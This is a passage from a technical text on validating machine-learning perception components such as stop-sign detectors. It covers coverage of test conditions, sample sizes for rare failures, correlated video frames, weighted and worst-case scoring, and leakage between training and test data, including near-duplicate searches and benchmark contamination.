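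Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with six photographs of a German motorway. They describe each by five factors: weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. These factors have 72 possible combinations and 57 possible pairs of values. The photographs cover 8% of the combinations but 56% of the pairs. The software then proposes the most useful next picture, a right-hand bend seen from the inner lane on a dry, cloudy night, which would add seven pairs. The advantage of counting pairs grows with the number of factors. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) gives an example with 3,486,784,401 combinations but 1,710 pairs.

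Wan and Wang (2026) point out in *M3-Test* that the number of images needed depends on what testers count as a factor. If the 164 fault settings are values of a single factor, every setting has to appear with all four levels of rain, which takes at least 656 images. If fault type and severity are separate factors, the minimum falls to 164, but a severe crack might then appear in only one image, with one level of rain.

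### What pairwise coverage misses

Pairwise testing comes from testing ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, one or two conditions cause most software failures, and nearly all involve no more than six. NIST therefore considers pairs insufficient and recommends covering combinations of four to six values for strong assurance.

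One test that combines two settings will usually find a program fault that depends on both, but a neural network may recognise a stop sign in one foggy picture and miss it in the next, so one test may not reveal the fault. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that a single image can satisfy the coverage target for a critical scenario.

Coverage also can't reveal a factor that nobody listed. Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks railway tracks in images, using a collection that covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels. Its weather labels included sun, rain and cloud but no fog. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the network's score for overlap between predicted and true areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

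Wan and Wang ran both a full set of tests and a reduced one to measure how much the reduced set misses. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs, each with 20 altered images, 20 altered wordings and all 400 combinations of the two. The image changes included blur and noise, and the text changes included typing errors.

Of the questions that the two Qwen models answered correctly under all 40 single changes, 26–29% failed under at least one combination. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests on these questions failed, so an average over all tests would have hidden the problem. Testing only the strongest changes would also have missed failures, because 11–14% of the questions that also passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at some weaker setting. In one case, slight blur and a few altered characters were each harmless, but together they changed the answer from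 "black" to "brown".

With 25 combined tests per question, pairwise selection found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and ordering tests by other models' failures found about 80%. Typing errors are very different from cracked lenses, so these percentages may not apply to a car. But the results suggest that testers should record which combinations made earlier detectors fail and try those first.

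Testers can also predict some results without running the tests. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) starts from the rule that if corruptions act independently, a model's accuracy under several at once should be the product of its accuracies under each. A model that is right 90% of the time under one corruption and 80% under another should then be right 72% of the time under both. Testers can check the rule by running the pairs. Where corruptions interact, *TestifAI* trains a second model on the results for one and two corruptions and uses it to predict the results for three and four. Its aggregate error was below 7%, and the method ran the tested model 60–80% fewer times. A low aggregate error can still include one badly wrong prediction, so the method is better suited to deciding what to test next than to accepting a detector.

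### Sample sizes when nothing fails

Testers need many examples of a case type to support a claim about how often the detector fails on it. They also need a limit to compare the failure rate with. Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing this limit on existing standards, the performance of a comparable system, or the views of experts and users.

Suppose the detector fails on a fraction p of all cases of one type, and testers draw n independent cases at random. The probability that it gets every one right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of this at or below 5%, they need

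(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

If p is 5%, this gives 58.4, so testers need 59 cases. If all 59 succeed, they can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. For small p, the required number is close to 3/p. Allowing one failure makes the test longer:

| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
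| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Testers have to choose between the two columns in advance. If they plan for 59 cases but extend the test to 93 after seeing one failure, a detector with a 5% failure rate has about a 7.5% chance of passing. The figures also assume that the cases are new to the developers, since reusing them weakens the result.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good detectors. A detector that fails 0.5% of the time is well within a 1% limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 cases in a row right. Developers may respond by adjusting the detector to pass, which *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) treats as a reasonable assumption. Testers need to limit false alarms in the same test, because a detector that reports a stop sign at every junction will never miss one.

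Testers usually want to make a claim about every fault, which takes 9,676 cases at 59 for each of the 164 settings. But *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), which uses the same formula for software that reads financial documents, warns that many separate 95% bounds do not give 95% confidence that all of them hold at once. If the detector failed 5% of the time on every setting, about eight of the 164 would still pass by luck. One remedy is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the settings, which raises the requirement to 158 cases each, or 25,912 in total.

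The method becomes impractical for very rare failures. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for key aircraft components. Ruling out a rate of one failure in a billion images would take about three billion images without an error. A leading image classifier was wrong on about one image in 100, even when allowed five guesses per image.

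Adding a second network helps much less if the two networks' failures are even slightly correlated. If each fails once in 10,000 images and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million. A correlation of just 0.01 raises that to about once in a million. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) calculates that, even with so low a correlation, testers would need at least 36.9 billion frames, and adds that such correlations are rare. A validation set can therefore support modest claims about a network, but it can't show that a car meets its whole safety target.

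### Frames from the same drive

The formula counts independent cases, and consecutive video frames are far from independent. Suppose the set has N frames in clips of m frames each, and r is the correlation between results within a clip. The effective number of frames is roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)r).

For 3,000 frames in clips of 30, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of cases is 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194. If none of the frames fail, a tester who ignores the correlation would claim a failure rate below 0.1%. With 194 effective cases, the limit is about 1.5%.

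This formula assumes that any two frames in a clip are equally correlated. In a long recording, frames further apart may be less correlated. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) then uses N(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ), where N is the number of steps and ρ is the correlation between one step and the next. With ρ at 0.8, a sequence of 18,000 steps is equivalent to about 2,000 independent ones.

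Testers can't estimate the correlation of failures from a test in which nothing failed. They can take a value from earlier tests or count clips instead. One hundred independent clips without a failure support the claim that fewer than 3% of such clips contain a failure. The clips must come from different scenes. Applying 41 faults to one clip creates 41 tests, but they all show the same sign on the same road.

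Correlation also changes how a frame-level score relates to the car's chance of missing a sign. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) calculates this chance when software needs several detections to confirm a sign. If the software needs three detections in five frames and the detector misses 5% of frames independently, the software fails to confirm about 0.12% of signs. If a fault makes all five frames succeed or fail together, it fails to confirm 5%. For lasting faults, testers should therefore score whole approaches to a sign as well as individual frames.

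### Why one pooled score misleads

Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of stop signs in clean images and 40% under a lens fault. If half the set shows the fault, the pooled miss rate is

0.5 × 0.5% + 0.5 × 40% = 20.25%.

If the fault affects one frame in 10,000 on the road, the expected rate is

0.9999 × 0.5% + 0.0001 × 40% ≈ 0.504%.

The first figure depends on how many faulty images the testers happened to include, and the second hardly reflects the fault at all.

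*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a similar example with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. At Germany's actual ratio of about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have obtained this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs by that ratio.

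A pairwise set needs this correction because it includes rare and common conditions in similar numbers. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) found that pairwise selections were spread roughly evenly over the categories. Selections covering combinations of three or four values resembled the training data even less.

Wiesbrock gets weights from a statistical model of the places where a system will work, such as a railway line. People enter how often each kind of weather, track or signal occurs, along with known connections, such as warmer days in summer. An algorithm fills in the remaining probabilities and draws test cases from them. This method is harder to apply to lens faults, because few people have reliable data on how often lenses crack.

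A severe failure is unacceptable even when the weights are perfect and the average is low. If a damaged lens affects one frame in 10,000, that could mean one car in 10,000 has a damaged lens. Its detector then misses 40% of signs on every trip until someone replaces the lens, and the low average over other cars does not make its passengers any safer.

A weighted average can also improve while performance under a fault gets much worse. If developers reduce the clean miss rate from 0.5% to 0.4% while the rate under the lens fault rises from 40% to 90%, the weighted average falls from 0.504% to 0.409%. Testers can guard against this by setting a maximum miss rate for each condition and reporting the weighted average separately.

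Results also need to be separated by the strength of the disturbance. *DeepCert* (Paterson, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested six traffic-sign classifiers as haze increased on a scale from 0 to 1. The most accurate classifier on clean images scored 98.8%, but another did better above a haze level of about 0.7. The paper also searched for the lowest haze level that made a model fail on each image, by repeatedly halving the range in which the failure began. This search shows how much haze a model tolerates, though it can miss a failure at a lower level if the model recovers in between.

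One of their results shows why testers should look at the images behind a score. At full haze every image was a plain block of colour, and the two best networks classified such a block as a 50 km/h sign, so that sign seemed almost immune to haze.

### Worst-case scores

Testers can't weight attacks by how often they occur, because attacks have no natural frequency. Someone who discovers that a sticker works can use it on every stop sign in a town, and last year's number of attacks is a poor guide to next year's. Testers should therefore report how well the detector performs against the most successful attack the threat model allows.

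The threat model determines what "most successful" means. Suppose testers try ten stickers in each of 100 scenes, and each sticker fools the detector in a different ten scenes, so the average failure rate is 10%. An attacker who can choose a sticker for each scene succeeds in all 100, but one who has to print a single design for every sign succeeds in ten. Testers should report the rate that matches the attacker they have described, and the attack budget.

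The worst result across fault settings is also useful, but chance exaggerates it. If a detector's true miss rate is 2% on all 164 fault settings and testers use 59 cases for each, the worst setting will typically have four or five misses, or 7–8%. Testers can run that setting again on new cases before concluding that the detector is especially weak there.

### Scoring refusals

When the expected response is a refusal, accuracy is not enough. Testers need three rates:

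- missed faults: the share of unusable inputs that the system accepts
- false alarms: the share of usable inputs that it refuses
- errors among accepted inputs: the share of accepted inputs to which it responds wrongly

Suppose a set has 800 usable frames and 200 in which a fault hides the sign. The monitor refuses 180 of the 200, so it misses 10% of the faults. It also refuses 40 of the 800, a false-alarm rate of 5%. The system accepts the remaining 780 frames, of which 760 are usable and 20 are faulty. If the detector makes eight mistakes on the 760, and all 20 missed faults count as errors, the error rate among accepted inputs is 28/780, or 3.6%.

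That last rate depends on the mixture of frames, just as a pooled score does. A larger share of alarms would be false on the road, where faults are rare. If one frame in 10,000 is unusable, this monitor would raise about 50,000 false alarms and 90 real ones in a million frames. A car could not stop for each alarm, so its software might wait for several in a row before reacting. Testers should then also record how long the system takes to react.

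A monitor can lower the error rate among accepted inputs by refusing more of them. Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign classifier missed 3.33% of signs in clean images and 32.6% in images with artificial snow. With a monitor, the miss rate in snow fell to 7.9% of the accepted images, but a monitor that refused nearly everything could achieve the same rate. The monitor only reduced the success rate of attacks that made other signs look like stop signs from 25.8% to about 22.5%.

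Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, score lidar detectors that reject uncertain detections. They compute the share of accepted detections that are wrong in each frame, then average it over frames. Because a frame with nothing accepted counts as zero, a detector that rejects everything gets a perfect score. They therefore also report how many correct detections are accepted, since each one rejected is a car missing from the driving software's input.

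### From the test set to the road

Several methods are meant to predict how a model will perform in conditions that its test set lacks. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) propose comparing the combinations of values in two datasets, on the theory that a model will do worse where the new data contains combinations missing from the old. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, used combination coverage to pick handwritten digits that were difficult for a classifier. Testers can use differences like these to see where a model may fail, but they can't calculate a failure rate from them.

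Patel and Jung tested whether a result carries over to different conditions. They used data from one condition, such as clear weather, to set the level of uncertainty at which a detector should reject a detection. They then applied that level unchanged in another condition, such as rain, and checked whether the share of wrong detections stayed within the permitted limit. They could conclude that the limit held, that it didn't, or that the data were insufficient to decide.

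With frames treated as independent, some thresholds broke the limit at long distances and in rain. Some thresholds met the limit in the new condition, but only by rejecting most of the correct detections. A common measure of how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect detections did not get worse in rain, so a team that relied on it would have missed the change.

Frames from one drive are related, however, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with whole recordings as the unit. KITTI and nuScenes, another driving dataset, then had too few recordings to show that any target limit held, and the analysis did not prove that any transfer failed either. Safety testers who want a result for rain therefore need enough separate drives in rain, no matter how many frames each drive contains.

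Some conditions will still be missing from any test set. If a fraction u of real driving falls in conditions that the testers never sampled, and the weighted error rate in the sampled conditions is e, the overall error rate is between (1 − u)e and (1 − u)e + u. With e at 0.5% and u at 1%, that is between about 0.5% and 1.5%. Adding more images of conditions already in the set can't narrow this range. Testers have to estimate u by checking how often recordings of ordinary driving contain conditions that are missing from the set.

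## Keeping the same scenes out of both sides

The sample sizes in the last section assume that every case is new to the model. Suppose testers use 59 cases to rule out a 5% failure rate, but 30 of those cases are altered copies of frames that the detector trained on and always gets right. A detector that fails on 5% of new cases then has a 23% chance of passing, instead of 5%. This is called leakage, which means that information from the held-back data has reached the model and made its results look better than they should.

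A blurred or attacked training image still shows the same scene, such as a sign in front of the same trees, and the network may recognise that scene from whatever the damage leaves intact. A correct answer on such an image is therefore weak evidence that the network can handle the same damage in a new scene.

The easiest way to cause leakage is to corrupt the images before splitting them. Suppose a team makes four corrupted versions of every frame, shuffles them together with the originals and holds back 20%. A held-back image has no other version in the training data only if the other four versions are also held back, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The other 99.8% of held-back images have a version of the same frame in the training data. If the team splits the clean frames first and then corrupts each part, no frame has versions on both sides. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning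 for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a medical review, applies the same rule to preprocessing, where developers should calculate settings such as average brightness from the training data alone.

Video needs more care because randomly splitting clean frames also puts the same scenes on both sides. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, and if a team holds back a random 20% of the frames, about 96% of those have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

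### Duplicates in CIFAR

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each contain 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Do we train on test data?*, Barz and Denzler (2019) searched both datasets for test images that duplicated training images. They trained a small network on the training images, used it to turn every image into a list of numbers, and used those lists to find the closest training image to each test image. One person reviewed the pairs, starting with the closest, and marked each as an exact duplicate, a near-duplicate (the same photograph with different processing), very similar or different.

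*Do We Train on Test Data? Purging CIFAR of Near-Duplicates* reports matches in the training data for 286 test images in CIFAR-10 (2.9%) and 891 in CIFAR-100 (8.9%). Its headline figures of 3.3% and 10% are slightly higher because they include duplicates within the test sets.

The network ResNet-110 misclassified none of the matched images in CIFAR-10 and 2.9% of those in CIFAR-100, compared with 5.3% and 26.1% of the full test sets. Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new images from the same source and retested six networks. The average error rate rose by 0.41 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.73 on CIFAR-100, or about 10% and 13% more errors. The ranking of the networks hardly changed, but an error rate that is too low by a tenth can still make a network seem to meet a safety limit that it exceeds.

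### Roads the model has seen before

Driving data can leak between training and test sets even when no images are duplicated. In *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2023) studied networks that draw a map of the nearby road from camera images. The standard split of the nuScenes dataset separates recordings by time, but the cars kept returning to the same streets, so 79.4% of validation samples and 85.5% of test samples were within 5 metres of a training sample. In another dataset, Argoverse 2, the figures were 45.0% and 41.9%.

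The researchers divided both collections by location and trained the networks again. The mean average precision of MapTRv2, the best camera-only network on nuScenes, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes and from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2. Training it on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives raised its score by up to 24.9 points with the original division, but by at most 0.7 with the geographic one, so the extra frames mostly helped it memorize streets.

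In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) looked for the same effect in planners, the networks that choose a car's path. They used NAVSIMv1, a driving benchmark in which 89.6% of test scenes are within 4 metres of a training scene. They trained one copy of each planner on the original split and another on a split by location, then scored both on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither copy had trained on these scenes, but the first had often trained on other drives through the same places. The score runs from 0 to 100 and covers collisions, leaving the road and progress.

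| Planner | Sensors | Original division | Geographic division | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Cameras and lidar | 87.5 | 81.4 | 6.1 |
| LTF | Cameras | 81.0 | 77.2 | 3.8 |
| DrivoR | Cameras | 93.2 | 89.7 | 3.4 |
| Ego-MLP | None | 64.3 | 62.8 | 1.5 |

Ego-MLP's only input is the car's own motion, so it can't recognise a place, and its loss roughly indicates how much comes from other differences in the training data. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive had passed within 5 metres in the same direction and 0.7 points elsewhere. The gap was about 7 points on scenes that only the first copy had trained on, so training on the same place helped almost as much as training on the exact scene.

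Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data, found no drop for DrivoR, and concluded that memorised places were an unlikely explanation for good driving scores. Their test included scenes that software had redrawn from new viewpoints. Poh and colleagues disagree with that conclusion. When they removed Pittsburgh and tested on the original recordings, DiffusionDrive and LTF each lost about 11 points on Pittsburgh scenes. They didn't test redrawn scenes, so both results could be correct.

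Cars often drive on familiar roads, where memorised details can help, but those details can become wrong when the roads change. Poh and colleagues show examples in which planners trained on the original split reproduced the labels of a place even where the cameras showed something else. A detector that has memorised a junction without a stop sign could miss one installed last week. Testers can include familiar places if they report those results separately.

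### Grouping and splitting

To avoid this kind of leakage, testers decide which recordings belong together, then put each whole group on one side of the split. For the stop-sign detector, they can start with all frames from one drive and add every other drive through the same junction. Date and device can matter too, because recordings from one day may show the same parked cars and roadworks, and recordings from one camera share its scratches and dead pixels. In medicine, testers usually group data by patient.

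Grouping by several properties can put all the data in one group. If one drive passes junctions A and B and another passes B and C, all three junctions end up in the same group, and a few more drives may add the rest of the city. To prevent this, testers can cut drives at the borders between regions. Lilja and colleagues drew regions by hand, with a similar mix of neighbourhoods, weather and times of day in each part. This reduced the share of nuScenes validation samples within 5 metres of a training sample to 0.9%.

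Poh and colleagues found no clear advantage more than 5 metres from a training drive, but they scored the paths that planners chose, not sign detection. Five metres is too short for a detector that has to find signs 80 metres away, because two frames 60 metres apart on the same approach can show the same sign. It is safer to keep every approach to a junction in one group.

A group split can also change the mixture of scenes. In the new NAVSIMv1 test set, Las Vegas's share rose from 33.5% to 55.6%. When Poh and colleagues scored both copies of LTF on the same scenes, the loss was 3.8 points, but it was only 0.3 when they scored each copy on its own test set. A team that made only the second comparison might have concluded that leakage was harmless. Lilja and colleagues also scored each network on the test data from its own split, so some of the drops they measured may come from a change in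 difficulty.

Sometimes people have the information they need to group related images but don't use it. *MalariaNet* describes a public collection of 27,558 blood-cell images from about 200 slides. Every filename contains the slide's identifier, but researchers usually split the images cell by cell. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis* reports that in one study of brain scans, accuracy was 94% when slices from one person could appear on both sides of the split and 66% when they couldn't.

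Some datasets can't be split by patient because they don't record which images belong to the same patient. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses one such public set, with 1,224 microscope images from 230 patients. Researchers can still look for near-duplicates in these sets.

### Searching for near-duplicates

Groups depend on records that can be wrong. A car's recorded location may have drifted, or a developer may have added a public dataset to the training data without noting where it came from. A search for similar images can catch some of these mistakes. The testers should run it, since it requires access to both sides, and they should follow the access rules that protect the set. They should search with the clean originals, because a frame with half its rows missing may no longer resemble the original.

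The simplest search uses a file hash, a short code calculated from every byte in a file. Changing one pixel or saving the image again gives a different code, so the search finds only identical files. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) examined a set of images made from computer programs. Every program had a unique hash, but 15.6% of the images were duplicates in content.

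A perceptual hash encodes the broad pattern of light and dark in an image, often in 64 bits. Similar images should have similar hashes, so testers count the bits that differ. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of pictures of discarded computer hardware, groups images whose hashes differ from that of the group's central image by at most six bits. With a random split, 75% of test images would have had another image from their group in the training data.

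Perceptual hashes can falsely flag many images as duplicates when all the images have the same layout. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, tried one on a set of chest X-rays in which more careful checks had found no duplicates. It flagged 93% of the test images, because chest X-rays look much alike at the level of detail a hash captures. Frames from a forward-facing car camera, with road below and sky above, could easily cause the same problem. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes the opposite error in scanned documents, where perceptual hashing misses many duplicates.

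Learned features, like those Barz and Denzler used, are lists of numbers from inside a neural network. Testers compare two images by the distance between their lists. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, tested this approach with CLIP features on 5,000 photographs. They altered the photographs in ways such as cropping, rotating and recolouring, then searched for the originals. At the similarity threshold they chose for near-identical images, they found every unaltered photograph but only 16% of the altered ones.

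They had set the threshold high to avoid false matches, which occurred in at most about 2 in 10 million pairs. At that rate, comparing 10,000 validation frames with a million training frames (10 billion pairs) could still give around 2,000 false matches.

Testers can first search for repeated scenes with a loose threshold, then check the candidates more closely. For scanned documents, *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* first compares learned features, then matches small visual details between the pages in each candidate pair and compares their text. For road scenes, the second check could match the corners of buildings and signs.

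### Setting the threshold

No similarity threshold is right for every collection, so people have to look at pairs above and below the one they choose. The definition of a duplicate can also greatly change the count. *Out-distribution aware Self-training in an Open World Setting* (2020) removed copies of CIFAR test images from the much larger collection that CIFAR came from. By an earlier definition, that collection held nearly 14 million near-duplicates of 10,000 test images. After inspecting examples and applying two measures of similarity, the researchers removed about 24,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 60,000 for CIFAR-100.

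Barz and Denzler stopped looking for duplicates once they had seen 20 pairs in a row without one. This saves time but can end the search too soon. If 5% of the next pairs were duplicates, there would still be a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 pairs. They also relied on one person's judgement. Another team reported duplicates for 8% of CIFAR-10's test images, more than twice as many as Barz and Denzler found.

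Vangala and colleagues searched brain scans for duplicates by comparing small grey versions of the images pixel by pixel. They counted two images as duplicates if the correlation was at least 0.98, which flagged 460 of 1,600 test images. To check this threshold, they raised it to 0.995, which still flagged 432, so the count did not depend much on the exact value. As a second check, they applied the same method to chest X-rays and found no duplicates.

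Testers can also plant duplicates to estimate how many the search misses. They might crop and recompress 200 training frames, hide them among the validation candidates, and count how many the search finds. If it finds 150, it probably misses about a quarter of copies altered in that way. It may miss a much larger share of photographs that show the same junction from another lane.

### Removing matches and recording origins

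If testers find a match before training starts, they can move both groups to the same side. After training, they have to remove the group from the validation set or ask the developers to retrain without the matching data. Removing only the matched frame isn't enough, because the frames before and after it show the same scene. Barz and Denzler replaced the images they removed and compared each replacement with its three nearest neighbours to avoid adding new duplicates.

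A leakage rate of zero after this step may only mean that the search found no more matches under its own definition. *E-Waste-Bench* reports zero because it keeps each group on one side. But two images in different groups, each within six bits of its own group's centre, can also be within six bits of each other, and the reported rate doesn't count such a pair. Altered copies normally stay with their source image, except when a group would exceed 500 images.

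Leaked images don't always raise a score, so testers can't rule out leakage just because a model does badly. Ramos and colleagues found 789 ImageNet validation images with identical copies in the training data. ResNet-50 classified only 30.2% of them correctly, compared with 80.4% of the whole validation set. Nearly all the copies had a different label in the training data, and the network seems to have remembered that label, which didn't match the one used for validation.

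Each image's record should list its original recording, its group, its side of the split and every image made from it. The fault manifest described earlier can hold much of this. Whole datasets need records too, because they can overlap. Vangala and colleagues found that one popular collection of brain scans contained 82.9% of another. Researchers who trained on the larger collection and used the smaller one as an independent test were mostly testing on training images.

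### Links that an image search misses

Vangala and colleagues trained nine kinds of network on the larger of those two collections, and removing its 460 duplicates raised average balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) by less than one percentage point. Other links between the training and test data remained. The researchers could trace 201 test images to an earlier release that included patient numbers, and 192 of these came from patients who also had scans in the training data.

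The source of a scan also revealed the diagnosis, because the scans without tumours came from a different collection. A program given only file information, such as image dimensions and file size, reached a balanced accuracy of 95.9% in predicting whether a scan showed a tumour. ResNet-50 reached 96.7% from the images. The networks weren't given the file information, but each source may leave learnable traces in the pixels.

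If every frame with a cracked lens comes from one damaged camera and every clean frame from another, a monitor might learn to recognise the camera instead of the crack. Testers can fit a new lens to the damaged camera and add clean frames from it. They can also check whether a simple program can predict the fault from file information alone.

Simulated scenes can share objects even when their locations differ. Two virtual towns may have different streets but use the same three-dimensional model of a stop sign and the same dozen trees. A detector that has learned that sign's exact shading will do well in both. Testers should therefore group simulated scenes by shared objects as well as by location.

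Pictures that software adds to frames also need to be kept separate between training and testing. If the developers train with 20 scratch patterns and the testers paste the same 20 onto frames of new roads, the test only repeats scratches used in training. Similarly, a printed patch that the developers used in adversarial training isn't new when it appears on another sign. Even when testers use a familiar kind of fault on purpose, they should create new examples of it.

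Shared labelling errors can also link the two sides. Suppose the same model labels both and misses 4% of stop signs. A detector that has learned to miss those signs scores 100%, although it finds only 96% of all stop signs. A detector that also finds the rest scores lower, because those detections count as false alarms. People can cause the same problem if one team labels both sides and habitually skips half-hidden signs. Using different labellers for each side, giving them written rules and checking the labels against the real junction make shared mistakes less likely.

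### Pretrained models

Developers often start from a pretrained network, which someone else has already trained on a large collection of images. They may not know which images that collection contained, so even if they keep perfect records of their own data, they could deliver a model that was trained on the validation images.

Ramos and colleagues measured this overlap for LAION, a public collection of about 400 million images from the web. LAION contained identical or nearly identical copies of 4.64% of the test images in ImageNet, 10.67% in OpenImages and 1.81% in Flickr30k. A version of CLIP trained on LAION correctly classified 67.7% of the ImageNet validation images that had near-identical copies in LAION, compared with 54.8% of a random sample of the same size. Removing those images lowered the overall score by only 0.6 points, because there were few of them.

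*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) similarly found that near-duplicates barely affected its test results after pretraining on the very large JFT-300M dataset. The effect could still be larger for a few types of case, such as unusual road signs or dramatic fog. People tend to share photographs of these online, so testers who download them to cover rare cases may be choosing images that are already in the network's pretraining data.

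The same problem affects language models tested on code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with tests to check a model's solution. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the original human fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details the other model had memorized. Another model rated how much specific information came out. When the rating was high, a further check made sure that GPT-5 hadn't given away the answer.

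All three models reproduced parts of the original fix or the problem's exact wording for some tasks. Claude repeated a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini produced details of one problem and its fix when given little more than an identification number. OpenAI did not report what percentage of the problems were contaminated. The audit's often-quoted 59.4% is the share of 138 difficult problems that had faulty tests or descriptions.

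OpenAI recommended another dataset, SWE-bench Pro, on which the same questioning showed fewer and milder signs of memorization. In a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken, so a dataset with less leakage can still be a poor test.

### Membership tests and new recordings

OpenAI's questioning is a kind of membership test, which infers from a model's behaviour whether its training data included a particular item. A positive result is convincing when the model produces a detail it could not have guessed. A negative result is much weaker evidence, since the questions may have been poor, or the model may benefit from an item in its training data without being able to repeat it.

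A stop-sign detector can't reproduce its training data as text, but testers could compare its confidence on images it may have trained on with its confidence on new ones. A difference may only mean that the suspect images are easier. Vangala and colleagues tried to correct for this with two models that had not trained on any of the study's brain-scan collections. One model scored 3.5 percentage points higher on the duplicated images than on the rest, and the other scored 10.1 points lower, so the researchers dropped the correction.

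New recordings give better evidence, because a frame recorded after a model's training data was complete can't be in that data, unless someone updates the model with later data. According to Ramos and colleagues, CLIP's developers searched their training data for copies of test images and found overlaps of up to 21.5%. They found none in artificial test sets or in those created after the training data was collected.

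But a new recording can show a place that is already in the training data. Poh and colleagues compared planners mostly on scenes from places in the first copy's training data, and that overlap was enough to raise its score. If a network was pretrained on undisclosed street photographs, testers can't be sure that any public junction is new to it. They could put up temporary signs on a private road, or film a junction before and after the council removes its stop sign. A detector that still reports the sign afterwards is relying on what it learned about the place in training.

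## Holding back whole kinds of corruption and attack

Every road and lens scratch in a safety validation set can be new to a detector that has trained on thousands of other scratches. The detector may then handle any new scratch but fail the first time the inside of a lens fogs up.

Hawkins and colleagues warn that fixing a model's failure on a single image may not fix the underlying weakness. Similarly, developers can fit a model to fog in general without improving how it handles dead pixels or lens flare, so testers need to hold back some kinds of failure as well as individual images. Ashmore and colleagues allow for this, saying that a verification set may include deliberately chosen elements that would be inappropriate in training data.

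### ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a widely used test of this kind. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs at five severities each, which makes 75 versions. Developers can use four extra types when choosing a model's settings.

| Category | Test types | Extra type for tuning |
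|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter, such as rain or mud on the lens |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Colour saturation |

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 types of corruption used for testing, because a network trained on them would seem more robust than it is. Anyone who does train on them should disclose it.

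Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each network with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For one type of corruption, the corruption error is

(sum of the network's error rates at the five severities) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at the same severities).

Suppose a network gets 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 65% of foggy images wrong as the fog thickens, and AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% wrong. The sums are 220 and 350, so the corruption error for fog is 220/350, or 63%. The mean corruption error is the average of this figure over all 15 corruption types.

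A network can get a good score just by being better at clean images, so a second version of the score subtracts each network's clean error rate at every severity. If the network gets 25% of clean images wrong and AlexNet gets 43.5% wrong, the relative corruption error for fog is (220 − 125) / (350 − 217.5), or 72%. ResNet-50 had a mean corruption error of 76.7% but a relative one of 105.0%. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on damaged images, but the damage reduced its accuracy slightly more.

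These scores are meant for comparing networks. A stop-sign detector needs a limit on its actual miss rate for each kind of fault, which a ratio to AlexNet's error rate can't provide.

### Training on one noise and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested how far training on one distortion helps with others. They trained networks based on ResNet-50 to sort photographs into 16 classes, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Two of their distortions look much alike to a person: uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns some pixels black and others white.

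A network trained on images with uniform noise recognised objects in such images better than people did. On salt-and-pepper noise, the same network did little better than chance. Training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise either.

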